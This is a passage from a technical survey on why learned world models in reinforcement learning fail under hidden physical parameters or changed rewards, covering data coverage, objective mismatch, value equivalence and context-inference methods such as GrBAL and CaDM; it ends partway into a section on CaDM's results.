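### The input leaves out the mass

The model's inputs are the position, the speed and the force. When all three are the same for both carts, the model must make the same prediction for both, although the true outcomes differ, so no setting of its weights can be right for both carts. *Context is Everything* (2022) gives a robot's link lengths and gear ratios as examples of such hidden factors. *PhysiCalWorld* (2026) points out that even with video, the current frame or a short history may not determine physical properties, so a model has to guess among several possible futures.

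*Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this failure with a robot arm that pushes a box to a target. A hidden weight shifted the box's centre of mass, while the task, goal and planner stayed the same. The scene looked the same, but the success rate fell from 85.3% to 0% in simulation and from 86.7% to 0% on the real robot. A policy without a world model also fell from 96% to 0% in simulation, so the weakness is not limited to world models.

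Past experience can supply the missing input. Solving the cart's equation for the mass gives

$$m = \frac{F\,\Delta t}{v_{t+1} - v_t}$$

so a single past transition in which a force of 1 produced a gain of 0.05 identifies the heavy cart. If the motor was off, both carts kept their speed and the transition contains no information about the mass. With imperfect sensors the push must also be strong enough. A force of 0.1 produces gains of 0.010 and 0.005, which a speed sensor with typical errors of 0.02 could not reliably tell apart.

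The experience that helps a model infer a hidden property depends on the property. In the simulated arena of *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026), a finger pushes an object whose mass, drag and stiffness change between episodes. A model can infer the mass from how much a push changes the object's speed, and the drag from how quickly the object slows as it glides, whatever its mass. Context encoders such as CaDM's learn to infer such properties from recent transitions.

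### Pooled data gives an average

An obvious response is to train on both carts. With equal amounts of data from each, a model that predicts a gain of $p$ has a mean squared error of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p - 0.10)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(p - 0.05)^2$$

This error is smallest at $p = 0.075$, which is wrong by 0.025 for each cart. It would be right for a cart of 1.33 kilograms, which is not in the data. Adding a million transitions from each cart would not move the minimum. Changing the proportions of the data reduces the error for one cart but increases it for the other. If 90% of the data come from the light cart, the model predicts 0.095, which is nearly right for the light cart and almost twice the true value for the heavy one. The plain dynamics model that Lee and colleagues used as a baseline minimises a squared error of this kind.

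A model that outputs a full probability distribution can do better on a single step, by giving gains of 0.05 and 0.10 a probability of one half each. But if a rollout draws a new gain at every step, the simulated cart's mass in effect keeps changing. After 20 steps from rest, the speeds in such rollouts average 1.5 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 0.11. The real carts reach 1.0 and 2.0, both more than four standard deviations away. Only about one rollout in 500,000 would draw the same gain at all 20 steps.

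An ensemble, a set of networks trained separately on the same task, does not solve the problem either. Disagreement among its members is a useful warning where data are scarce, but with plenty of data from both carts, members that minimise squared error would all settle near 0.075 and agree.

Seo and colleagues showed the same conflict in a simulated four-legged ant. They disabled one leg at a time and applied the same action, with a little noise, from the same starting position. The next positions formed a separate cluster for each disabled leg, although the original simulation is deterministic. The average of these clusters can be a position that none of the ants would reach.

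### Errors build up over a rollout

A planner needs predictions much further than one step ahead, so even an error of 0.05 in a single step can matter. The table shows the heavy cart's motion from rest under a constant force of 1, alongside the predictions of the model trained on the light cart. Speeds are in metres per second and distances in metres.

| Step | Predicted speed | True speed | Predicted distance | True distance |
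|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The speed error grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the distance error grows with the square of the number of steps. The pooled model halves the speed error on the heavy cart to 0.5 after 20 steps, but it makes an error of the same size on the light cart.

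The cart is a mild case, because the model makes the same error wherever the cart is. In a walking robot, a wrong prediction can become the input to a worse one. If the predicted foot is still in the air when the real foot has landed, the rollout leaves out the impact and every later step starts from the wrong posture. Lee and colleagues gave their models ten past states from CartPole and Pendulum systems with unseen parameters and had them predict the next 20 steps given the true actions. The plain model's predictions became inaccurate at later steps.

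Replanning from the observed state at every step limits the effect of prediction errors, because the robot follows each rollout only briefly. But the planner still ranks candidate actions by complete rollouts, so errors late in a rollout can change which action it chooses now.

### Planning favours overestimated actions

Suppose the heavy cart is travelling towards a wall at 1 metre per second. Its brakes can apply a force of at most 1, and the agent earns reward for speed and a large penalty for a collision. The stopping distance is $mv^2/2F$, which is 0.5 metres for the light cart and 1 metre for the heavy one. Braking 1.2 metres from the wall is safe with either cart. The model trained on the light cart predicts more reward for braking at 0.5 metres, because the cart travels fast for longer and still stops in time. The planner therefore brakes late, and the heavy cart hits the wall at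 about 0.7 metres per second. Replanning during braking does not help, because the cart is already braking as hard as it can.

The model was right that early braking was safe and wrong about late braking, and the planner chose late braking because of the error. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives this a general definition. With $J_p(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the real dynamics and $J_{\hat p}(\pi)$ for its expected return in the model, the model is exploitable if there are two policies for which

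$$J_{\hat p}(\pi) > J_{\hat p}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_p(\pi') > J_p(\pi)$$

The paper proves, for finite sets of states and actions, that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large set of policies. If the set includes policies that change over time, and returns vary across policies both in the model and in reality, then either the policies rank in the same order in both, or the model reverses the order of at least one pair. The theorem does not imply that the reversal causes a large loss of real return, or that a planner will find it.

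In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured how readily a planner finds such errors. In their AntMaze task, a simulated ant walks through a maze to a goal. The planner repeatedly adjusts a sequence of actions to reduce the predicted distance to its current target in the model's latent space. The researchers also executed the plans from the same simulator states to find the real distance. The first ten adjustments reduced the real distance from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 adjustments it was 23.4, although the predicted distance had kept falling. The gap between the two, which they call optimism, nearly doubled from 8.6 to 16.7.

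In a second comparison, optimism averaged 1.9 for action sequences taken from the training data and 17.4 for sequences found by search. The model picked the best of eight searched plans 12% of the time, which is no better than chance. These errors occurred with the dynamics unchanged, and a change in mass or friction adds more errors for the search to find.

This happens partly because nothing keeps the search close to the training data. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that optimised action sequences push a model into states it rarely or never encountered in training, where its errors are large. More data can help in such cases. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a world model that predicted that a robot arm would pick up a cube even when its grasp missed. Retraining on the planner's own failed attempts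 raised the success rate in every setting tested, in one case from 66.6% to 84.8%. The model had lacked examples of what happens after a missed grasp, and the failed attempts provided them.

### Baseline failures in the CaDM experiments

In 2020, Lee and colleagues measured how much return earlier methods lost on unseen dynamics. The table gives average returns over five runs for the plain model and for PE-TS, an ensemble of five networks that each predict a probability distribution.

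| Task | Model | Training | Moderate | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | plain | 1,561 | 1,027 | 687 |
| HalfCheetah | ensemble | 4,347 | 2,020 | 1,422 |
| CartPole | plain | 177 | 125 | 106 |
| CartPole | ensemble | 194 | 171 | 143 |
| Pendulum | plain | −419 | −928 | −1,171 |
| Pendulum | ensemble | −577 | −986 | −1,221 |
| CrippledHalfCheetah | plain | 1,005 | 870 | 577 |
| CrippledHalfCheetah | ensemble | 1,847 | 1,917 | 1,228 |
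| SlimHumanoid | plain | 1,120 | 1,004 | 1,156 |
| SlimHumanoid | ensemble | 1,340 | 759 | 810 |

On HalfCheetah, the ensemble lost 54% of its training return in the moderate scenarios and 67% in the extreme ones. CartPole, which has a maximum return of 200, is similar to the cart example because the agent can only push left or right, and the strength of the push is one of the hidden parameters. On CartPole, the plain model lost 29% of its training return in the moderate scenarios and 40% in the extreme ones.

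The ensemble, however, did slightly better in the moderate CrippledHalfCheetah scenarios than in training. The plain model's SlimHumanoid scores barely changed, but those scores were already very low in training and had little room to fall.

Lee and colleagues did not train specialists for comparison, so the model may not account for all of the drop in return. But the ensemble's prediction error on HalfCheetah rose quickly once the mass was outside the training range, so the model caused at least part of the drop.

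The hidden context also appears to have hurt performance inside the training range, where averaging would be harmful. Adding CaDM's context encoder to the ensemble raised the HalfCheetah training return from 4,347 to 8,264. Giving the plain model the last ten transitions as extra input lowered its training return from 1,561 to 1,301. Even when the history reveals the mass, it helps only if the network learns to extract the mass from it.

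### Hansen and Wang's case for data coverage

Hansen and Wang (2026) offer a simpler explanation in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They argue that world models hallucinate, producing rollouts that look plausible but depart from the real dynamics, mainly because the training data cover the possible states and actions poorly. On this view, a failing model needs better data more than a larger network.

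To test this, Hansen and Wang built MMBench2, a dataset of 65,600 recorded episodes, or 427 hours of video, from 210 simulated control tasks. It includes the true actions and rewards, and every task comes with a working simulator, so researchers can collect more data where a model fails. The behaviour ranges from expert control to random actions and human play. They used 200 tasks for pretraining and held out the other 10.

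Their world model has 350 million parameters and largely follows Dreamer 4, a successor to DreamerV3. A tokenizer compresses each video frame into a latent code and can turn codes back into images. A second network predicts the next code from the actions and up to 24 frames of history, starting with random noise and refining it over several substeps. *MMBench2 World Model Checkpoints* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) provides public weights for the pretrained model and two later versions.

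They distinguish three types of failure:

- In perceptual hallucination, the tokenizer misrepresents the scene before any prediction takes place. Given an unfamiliar maze, it may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from the training data.
- In action-marginalised hallucination, the prediction hardly depends on the action. Hansen and Wang test for this by shuffling the actions among examples. If the prediction error rises by less than 10%, they count the actions as ignored.
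- In scene-diverging hallucination, the rollout comes to include impossible events, such as a ball in Pong that jumps back into play after a point. They count a rollout as divergent if it is no closer to the real video than a still copy of the last frame.

Hansen and Wang also propose three predictors of failure that don't require knowing the true future. The round-trip residual measures how much a predicted code changes when the tokenizer turns it into an image and back. Flow instability measures how much the prediction still changes in the later refinement substeps. Inter-seed variance measures how far predictions spread when they start from different random noise. Fast-moving scenes inflate all three, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the typical amount of motion. On about 9,000 held-out clips, higher values were associated with worse rollouts, with a rank correlation of about 0.80 in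 magnitude.

Picking out individual failures is a harder test for the predictors. The usual score is the probability that a failure gets a higher value than a non-failure, with 0.5 as chance. The three predictors scored 0.87 to 0.89 for ignored actions and 0.92 to 0.94 for divergent scenes. The amount of motion alone scored 0.93 for divergent scenes, so the predictors add very little there. The number of training frames per task scored only 0.60 and 0.53 respectively. If coverage explains these failures, it must mean variety within a task, because the amount of footage predicts them only slightly better than chance.

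### Resampling and 50 new trajectories

Ordinary training draws frames at random, which favours tasks with long episodes. The 20 largest tasks in MMBench2 supply 26% of the frames and the 20 smallest only 0.7%. Hansen and Wang trained each of the two networks for another 30,000 steps, drawing every task equally often and using no new data. Rollout quality on held-out clips from the 200 training tasks improved by 0.88 decibels, or roughly 18% less squared pixel error, and all three predictors fell. The extra training made no real difference on the ten unseen tasks, where rollouts remained about 12 decibels worse than a still image.

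They collected 50 trajectories for each of those tasks in several ways and trained both networks further. The planning score below runs from 0 to 1, and random actions score 0.118.

| Source of new data | Rollout quality relative to a still image (dB) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| none | −12.52 | 0.276 |
| no movement | +0.66 | 0.163 |
| random actions | +2.66 | 0.228 |
| curiosity | +3.00 | 0.325 |
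| expert policy | +2.84 | 0.362 |
| human play | +3.89 | 0.362 |
| all sources combined | +4.02 | 0.390 |

In the curiosity condition, the agent seeks out trajectories with a high round-trip residual, where the model is likely to fail. It scored 0.325, about 90% of the score achieved with expert or human data, without needing either. Each score averages only three episodes per task, so the rise from 0.276 is weak evidence of improvement. Random data improved prediction by 15 decibels but lowered the planner's score, another case in which prediction error and return both fell.

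Most of the improvement in prediction came from the tokenizer. When Hansen and Wang retrained only the dynamics network on random data, rollouts stayed about 11 decibels worse than a still image. So on these new tasks, the model failed mainly because it could not represent the scene, which is a different problem from an unknown mass.

### Would more data help the cart?

Even if a dataset covered all states and actions, with unlimited examples of both carts at every position and speed and under every force, a model whose input omits the mass would still predict 0.075. More data of the same kind cannot correct this, because the model's input would still lack the mass.

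Coverage matters again once the model receives the mass or can infer it. Suppose the model fits a straight line through the two known cases, a gain of 0.10 at 1 kilogram and 0.05 at 2 kilograms. At 1.5 kilograms it predicts 0.075, close to the true 0.067. At 3 kilograms it predicts no gain, but the true gain is 0.033. Data from a heavier cart would correct this error. Hansen and Wang's claim therefore holds for the cart only if the training data cover the context as well as the state and action, and the model can tell one context from another.

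Lee and colleagues tested this directly on CartPole. When they widened the range of training scenarios, the plain model did no better on unseen scenarios, while the same model with a context encoder improved. This is one simple task, but the result matches the prediction from the cart example.

Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026), in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, found something similar in DreamerV3 on the Control Suite's walker. They varied friction from 0.1 to 1.7 times its normal value and measured how far the torso's vertical motion departed from constant speed over 64 steps. This measure changed with friction in the real simulation but showed no detectable change in the model's rollouts, even after training on the full range of friction. However, each rollout started from only five observed steps, less than one stride, which may reveal little about friction. The difference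 between the real and imagined trends after varied training was also too uncertain to rule out chance.

Hansen and Wang's model has more information about which dynamics apply than the cart model does. It receives 24 frames of history, and the images can indicate the dynamics because different tasks often look different. Their results support the coverage explanation for unfamiliar scenes and behaviour, but they report no test in which mass or friction changes while the scene looks the same.

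Hidden physics could also make inter-seed variance, one of Hansen and Wang's predictors, unreliable. A generative model trained on both carts without information about their masses would split its predictions between 0.05 and 0.10. Inter-seed variance would then be high even where data are plentiful, and an agent guided by it would keep collecting data on the carts without improving the model. Hansen and Wang's curiosity experiment used the round-trip residual, so this problem does not affect its result.

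New data can adapt a model that has no input for the context, but the model may then do worse in the original context. Suliga and colleagues kept the pretrained weights fixed and trained small correction networks on three episodes with the weighted box, which brought success on the real robot back to 90%. In simulation, a corrected model succeeded in 54% of 50 runs with the original box, compared with 85.3% for the uncorrected model. Similarly, retraining on the heavy cart would move the prediction from 0.10 to 0.05, which would be wrong for the light cart.

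## Why a model fails when only the reward changes

The dynamics $p(s'|s,a)$ do not depend on the reward. A cart gains the same speed from the same push whether the agent earns points for going fast or for standing still. A perfect dynamics model would therefore work for any goal, provided the agent knew the new reward function and could plan well enough.

Learned models sometimes come close to this. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a latent dynamics model on recordings, without rewards, of a dot moving in two rooms joined by a door. To reach a goal, the planner chose actions that brought the predicted latent state close to the goal's latent state. For a new task, escaping from a pursuer, the researchers only reversed the sign of the planner's cost, so that it maximised the distance to the pursuer. HILP, a model-free method, had beaten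 the agent at reaching goals by 100% to 79.6%. Without further training, the agent escaped more successfully than HILP.

This experiment was unusually favourable to transfer because the data covered both rooms well, the latent state was learned without reward, and the planner used no learned reward or value predictor. Most agents learn their models while pursuing one goal, and that goal influences the data they collect, the latent state, and the reward and value predictors.

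### The old goal determines the data

Suppose a simulated cheetah earns reward for running at 2 metres per second. The data it collects soon consist mostly of strides near that speed. If the target rises to 6 metres per second, the planner needs predictions of how hard the feet hit the ground at a speed the cheetah has never reached, so the model has to extrapolate.

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, observed this failure on CartPole. Their agent learned a model while balancing the pole with the cart at position 0. They then kept the model but changed the reward so that the agent had to balance the pole at other positions. The agent did well near 0 and worse further out, where it had less data. The data had become concentrated around 0 over successive trials, so more practice on the old goal would have added little of the data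 needed for the new ones.

Data from an expert can also teach a model to ignore the action. In Push-T, an expert that is far from the block almost always moves towards it, so the state alone reveals the action. *AnyGoal* explains that a model trained on such data may learn

$$T^{\pi}(s'|s) = \int p(s'|s,a)\,\pi(a|s)\,da$$

which predicts what happens next if the expert $\pi$ is in control, whatever action the planner proposes. To test for this, the researchers held the state fixed and changed the action. The predictions changed least in regions where the goal most restricted the expert's behaviour. A planner with a new goal needs to know the effects of the actions the expert did not take.

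*AnyGoal* also tests models that receive the true state instead of images, which rules out errors in representing the scene. Planning with these models remained effective on new goals that required only free movement, but it deteriorated on goals that involved contact with objects, where prediction errors often grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000. A model can often learn the effect of an action in free movement separately from the positions of other objects, but during contact the effect depends on both the action and those positions. The new goal may require combinations of the two that are rare in the data.

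### Objective mismatch

Even where data are plentiful, the model is trained to maximise the likelihood of the recorded next states, while the planner maximises reward. Lambert and colleagues call this difference objective mismatch. They compared likelihood with reward for 1,000 CartPole models and 2,400 HalfCheetah models. Models with higher likelihood on expert trajectories tended to achieve higher reward, but there was no clear trend for likelihood on data from the whole state space.

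They also showed that a small change to a model can worsen control without lowering the model's likelihood. They started from a CartPole model with which the planner earned a reward of 176, then adjusted only the last layer, about 1% of the parameters, to minimise the reward without reducing the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly.

Their proposed remedy gives more weight to errors near the optimal trajectory:

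$$\text{weight}(s,a) \propto e^{-d^*(s,a)}$$

where $d^*$ is the distance from that trajectory. This helped the agent learn CartPole from small datasets, but it requires knowing the optimal trajectory in advance. It also ties the model more closely to one goal. If the new optimal trajectory lies elsewhere, it passes through states where training gave errors little weight.

Wei, Lambert and colleagues survey the many other remedies in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023). *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that the mismatch is often acceptable when an agent has a single task but becomes critical to solve when the environment changes.

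### Value-equivalent models

One family of remedies trains the model to be right only where its predictions affect value. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise with the Bellman operator, which computes the expected reward for one step plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma v(s')\right], \qquad a \sim \pi(\cdot|s),\; s' \sim p(\cdot|s,a)$$

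A learned model has its own version of this operator, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v$ for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$. It may be inaccurate in any way that does not affect these results.

Suppose a robot moves on a floor of 10 by 10 squares. Its state is $(x, y)$, and each action moves it one square east, west, north or south unless a wall is in the way. The old reward is the robot's new $x$. A latent state that keeps $x$ and discards $y$ is enough to predict this reward. The table shows what happens from the square (2, 5).

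| Action | True next state | Next latent state | Old reward, $x$ | New reward, $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| east | (3, 5) | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| west | (1, 5) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| north | (2, 6) | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| south | (2, 4) | 2 | 2 | 4 |

This model predicts every old reward correctly, and planning with it gives the best possible policy for that reward. It fails for the new reward because north and south lead to the same latent state, so any reward predictor that takes the latent state as input must give both the same reward. Training a new reward predictor does not help unless the encoder also learns to keep $y$.

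DreamerV3 would have to keep $y$ to reconstruct an observation that includes it. TD-MPC2's loss does not require this when the only reward is $x$, because a latent state without $y$ predicts the next latent state, the reward and the value perfectly. A trained network may still retain some information about $y$ by accident.

Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as $\Pi$ and $\mathcal{V}$ grow. For finite sets of states and actions and a known reward, $m$ suitably independent policies and $k$ independent functions leave a set of transition models with dimension at most

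$$|\mathcal{S}|\,\big(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| - mk\big)$$

On the floor, which has 100 states and 4 actions, this reaches zero with 4 policies and 100 functions, leaving only the true model. At most ten of these functions can depend on $x$ alone. Adding a task that rewards $y$ forces the model to track $y$ too, which is a reason to train on several rewards.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) supports this by working in the opposite direction, from an agent's behaviour to a world model. It recovers the dynamics of a randomly generated 20-state environment, and the recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent learns to achieve longer-horizon goals.

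### The case for value-aware training

Discarding information makes a model smaller. A complete table of the floor's dynamics has 400 entries, one for each state-action pair, while the latent model needs 40. If the state also included a lamp with ten brightness levels that had no effect on movement or reward, the complete table would grow to at least 4,000 entries, while the latent model would still need 40.

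A network with limited capacity cannot model everything accurately. Murphy gives the example of a model trained on images, which may use its capacity on the background because those pixels contribute most to the squared error, and neglect a small moving object that matters for control. Grimm and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can select a model with errors in value even when the network could represent one with none. In their experiments on two small grid tasks and CartPole, value-equivalent models led to better policies than maximum-likelihood models, especially when the models had the least capacity.

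MuZero, an agent that plays board and video games by planning with a learned model, trains that model only to predict future rewards, values and actions, according to *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021). MuZero shows that this approach works on a large scale. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) points out that conventional training can waste effort on irrelevant aspects of the environment because it ignores how the agent will use the model.

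*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that even before the reward changes, MuZero's model is poor at evaluating policies it has not encountered in training. MuZero's search reduces this problem by favouring actions suggested by its learned policy, where the model is more accurate. A new reward usually requires a new policy, which removes this protection. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan et al., 2025) proves that the usual value-aware losses, including MuZero's, do not always recover the correct model and value function, and proposes corrections.

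Value-aware training therefore makes sense when the goal is fixed or the designer can list the goals in advance. Xiong and colleagues criticise it for making world models specific to one task, although MrCoM keeps a value term shared across scenarios.

### Reward and value predictors

Even a model trained on good data, with a complete latent state, usually has predictors for the old goal. The reward predictor is easy to replace if the designer can write the new reward as a function of the state. The value predictor is harder to replace because it estimates the sum of future rewards for the old goal, under a policy that pursued that goal.

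TD-MPC2's planner adds a value estimate to the rewards it predicts over the first $H$ steps. If every step gives the same reward indefinitely, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 3$, the first three steps contribute only $1 - 0.99^3$, or about 3%, of the discounted return, and the value estimate supplies the other 97%. If a researcher replaced only the reward predictor, the planner would therefore still mostly optimise for the old goal. Dropping the value estimate would require much longer rollouts, in which errors build up. The agent could instead learn a new value function from imagined rollouts with the new reward, but this works only if the model is accurate in the states the new goal requires. DreamerV3 would have to retrain both its critic and its actor.

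### Task Aware Dreamer

Often an agent does not know the new reward function and has to infer the goal from the rewards it receives. In *Task aware dreamer for task generalization in reinforcement learning*, Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2023) study this problem with fixed dynamics. A policy that takes only states and actions as input behaves the same way in every task. They prove that its average return across the tasks therefore equals its return on a single task with the averaged reward. If half the tasks reward running forwards and the other half reward running backwards equally, the rewards cancel and every such policy averages zero.

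Task Aware Dreamer, or TAD, modifies Dreamer, the predecessor of DreamerV3. It feeds the previous reward into the recurrent part of the latent state:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$$

Two tasks that look identical can then have different latent states. TAD also trains the model to identify which training task $m$ produced the data. It maximises

$$\sum_t \Big[\ln p(o_t|h_t,z_t) + \ln p(r_t|h_t,z_t) - D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z_t|h_t,o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_t)\big) + \ln p(m|h_t,z_t)\Big]$$

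The first two terms correspond to DreamerV3's prediction loss and the third to its dynamics and representation losses. The last term is new, and a second version of TAD replaces it with a contrastive term that pulls together the embeddings of data from the same task and pushes apart those from different tasks.

TAD's advantage over Dreamer depends on whether the tasks conflict. When Ying and colleagues trained agents on the walker to stand and to walk, Dreamer scored 992 and TAD 995. When the tasks were walking and lying flat, Dreamer scored 450 and TAD 855. Their theory predicts Dreamer's low score on the second pair. In an idealised version of that pair, a policy that cannot see rewards earns at most half the best possible return.

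Agents trained on target speeds of 0.5, 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0 were also tested, without further training, on unseen targets of 1.0 and 2.5. They earned reward only when their speed was near the target. The table gives average returns over five seeds, out of a maximum of 1,000.

| Agent | Cheetah, training | Cheetah, test | Walker, training | Walker, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 250 | 3 | 198 | 10 |
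| MAMBA | 568 | 476 | 105 | 100 |
| TAD (task-identification version) | 937 | 910 | 241 | 157 |

Dreamer scored 250 on the cheetah, which is what an agent would earn by always running at one of the four training speeds. Such an agent would earn almost nothing at the test speeds. TAD speeds up until the rewards show that it has reached the target, then holds its speed. On the walker, TAD did poorly even in training, and its test score had a standard deviation of 130.

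Both test speeds lie between training speeds, so the cheetah result does not show that TAD can run faster than the speeds it was trained on. TAD addresses the agent's ignorance of the goal but not the data problem. It also needs informative rewards early enough to act on them. Ying and colleagues construct tasks in which the only reward depends on a single action at the end, so the agent cannot work out which task it faces before taking that action.

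### Pretraining on data from different policies

Xiong and colleagues varied the data that an agent receives before its goal changes. They kept the dynamics fixed and drew target speeds from between zero and half the robot's top speed. The pretraining data came from policies that aimed for exactly half the top speed. The expert data came from the best policy, the medium data from one with half its return, the mixed data from policies at various stages of training, and the random data from a random policy. After pretraining, each agent had 100,000 steps in the target scenario to adapt. DreamerV3 scored:

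| Pretraining data | Hopper | Walker | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| expert | 63.2 | 59.4 | 64.7 |
| medium | 53.1 | 58.5 | 51.8 |
| mixed | 54.7 | 49.0 | 46.8 |
| random | 42.1 | 41.6 | 36.8 |

Even after 100,000 steps of adaptation, the score was 33% lower on Hopper, 30% lower on Walker and 43% lower on Cheetah with random pretraining data than with expert data. Xiong and colleagues report no error bars, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise. But MAMBA, CaDM and MrCoM also scored lower with random data on all three robots, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

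The experiment does not show why. Random actions rarely make a robot run, so the random data may have lacked the speeds that the new goals required. The expert data may have been narrow, but they came from a robot that ran at the top of the target range and had to pass through lower speeds to get there. No robot had to run faster than the pretraining policies had aimed for, which would have been a harder test of coverage.

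The world model and the policy may also have kept improving during adaptation. Without an agent trained from scratch for the same 100,000 steps to compare against, the results cannot show whether expert data helped, random data hurt, or both.

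## Inferring the hidden dynamics from recent experience

A single push, if strong enough, reveals whether a cart weighs 1 kilogram or 2. Since 2018, researchers have built world models that extract such information from recent transitions and use it in their next predictions, so that one trained model can serve robots with different masses, damping or broken joints. The methods differ mainly in whether they store the information in the model's weights, a recurrent memory, a short context vector or a choice among several predictors.

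### Adapting the weights: GrBAL and ReBAL

Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, trained a dynamics model to be easy to adapt. Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that predict well. Their version, a form of meta-learning, looks for parameters that predict well after a quick update on recent data. At time $t$, an update rule $u_\psi$ uses the last $M$ transitions to turn $\theta$ into $\theta'$, and the loss measures how well $\theta'$ predicts the next $K$ transitions:

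$$\min_{\theta,\psi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=t}^{t+K-1}\log \hat p_{\theta'}(s_{k+1}|s_k,a_k)\right], \qquad \theta' = u_\psi(\text{last } M \text{ transitions},\, \theta)$$

In the gradient-based version, GrBAL, the update is one step of gradient ascent on the likelihood of the recent transitions, with step size $\psi$:

$$\theta' = \theta + \psi\,\nabla_\theta\, \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=t-M}^{t-1}\log \hat p_\theta(s_{m+1}|s_m,a_m)$$

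In the recurrent version, ReBAL, the transitions change the hidden state of a recurrent network, and $\psi$ stands for the weights that control this change. After every action the agent goes back to the original $\theta$ and repeats the update with the newest transitions. The agent therefore doesn't need to detect when the dynamics have changed, but the method does assume that they stay roughly constant over one short segment.

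In the cart example, suppose the model has a single parameter $w$, its estimate of $1/m$, and predicts a speed gain of $wF\Delta t$. Suppose meta-training has produced an initial value of $w = 0.75$ and a step size of 50 on the squared error. After one push with a force of 1, the gradient step moves $w$ to the correct value for each cart, 0.5 for the heavy one and 1.0 for the light one. But the change in $w$ grows with the square of the force. After a push of 0.5, $w$ moves only a quarter of the way to the correct value. After a push of 2 on the heavy cart, it overshoots to −0.25, and the model predicts that pushing the cart forwards will slow it down. A real network averages over many transitions, which reduces the problem, but a gradient step with a fixed step size is still a crude way to estimate mass.

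Nagabandi and colleagues tested both versions in MuJoCo on a cheetah that had a disabled joint, ran on slopes or ran on floating blocks, and on an ant with a crippled leg. The baselines were a plain dynamics model and the same model with gradient updates at test time but no meta-training. With the equivalent of 1.5 to 3 hours of experience, GrBAL beat both baselines in every test. On the floating blocks, and when an ant's leg failed mid-episode, it even beat a model trained on unlimited data from the test environment.

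They also trained GrBAL on a small six-legged robot, using about 30 minutes of random driving on each of carpet, styrofoam and turf. GrBAL followed set paths on these surfaces about as well as the plain model, which does not adapt. It did clearly better than the plain model when the robot lost a leg, climbed a slope, pulled a load or had a miscalibrated position estimate, none of which had occurred in training.

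### CaDM: a separate context encoder

Lee and colleagues argued in 2020 that GrBAL and ReBAL overburden a single network, which has to work out the current dynamics and also predict the next state. CaDM gives the first job to a context encoder $g$. It reads the last $K$ transitions and produces a context vector of ten numbers:

$$z_t = g\big((\Delta s_{t-K}, a_{t-K}), \dots, (\Delta s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big), \qquad \Delta s_i = s_{i+1} - s_i$$

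Two predictors take this vector as an extra input. The forward predictor $f(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t,z_t)$ gives the next state, and the backward predictor $b(s_t|s_{t+1},a_t,z_t)$ works out the current state from the next one. Training adjusts the encoder and both predictors together to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=t}^{t+M-1}\Big[\log f(s_{i+1}|s_i,a_i,z_t) + \beta \log b(s_i|s_{i+1},a_i,z_t)\Big]$$

where $K$ and $M$ are 5 or 10, and the weight $\beta$ of the backward loss is between 0.25 and 1. Every prediction in the sum starts from a recorded state, so the loss does not train the model on its own rollouts. It covers several steps only in the sense that one context vector, computed at time $t$, has to serve for $M$ transitions in a row.

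In the cart example, an encoder could output the speed gain per unit of force, which is $z = 0.05$ for the heavy cart and $z = 0.10$ for the light one. The forward predictor would then compute $v_{t+1} = v_t + zF$ and the backward predictor $v_t = v_{t+1} - zF$, with no error for either cart. The model trained on pooled data without an encoder was wrong by 0.025 for both.

The example also shows the purpose of some design choices. Using state differences removes the cart's position and absolute speed, which don't depend on the mass, from the encoder's input. The sum over $M$ steps favours information that stays useful, such as the mass, over passing details of the last few transitions that may help with the next prediction but not with one ten steps later. Lee and colleagues added the backward predictor to keep the encoder from focusing too narrowly on the forward dynamics it sees in training.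 For the cart, the backward predictor would add little because it needs the same number as the forward predictor.

CaDM plans with the cross-entropy method, which samples candidate action sequences and refines them. On the MuJoCo tasks, it compares 200 candidates of 30 actions each. After each action it takes, CaDM adds the new transition to the history and recomputes $z_t$, while its weights stay fixed.

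### Where CaDM helped

The table gives average returns over five runs in the moderate test scenarios. "Stacked" is the plain model with the last few transitions as extra inputs.

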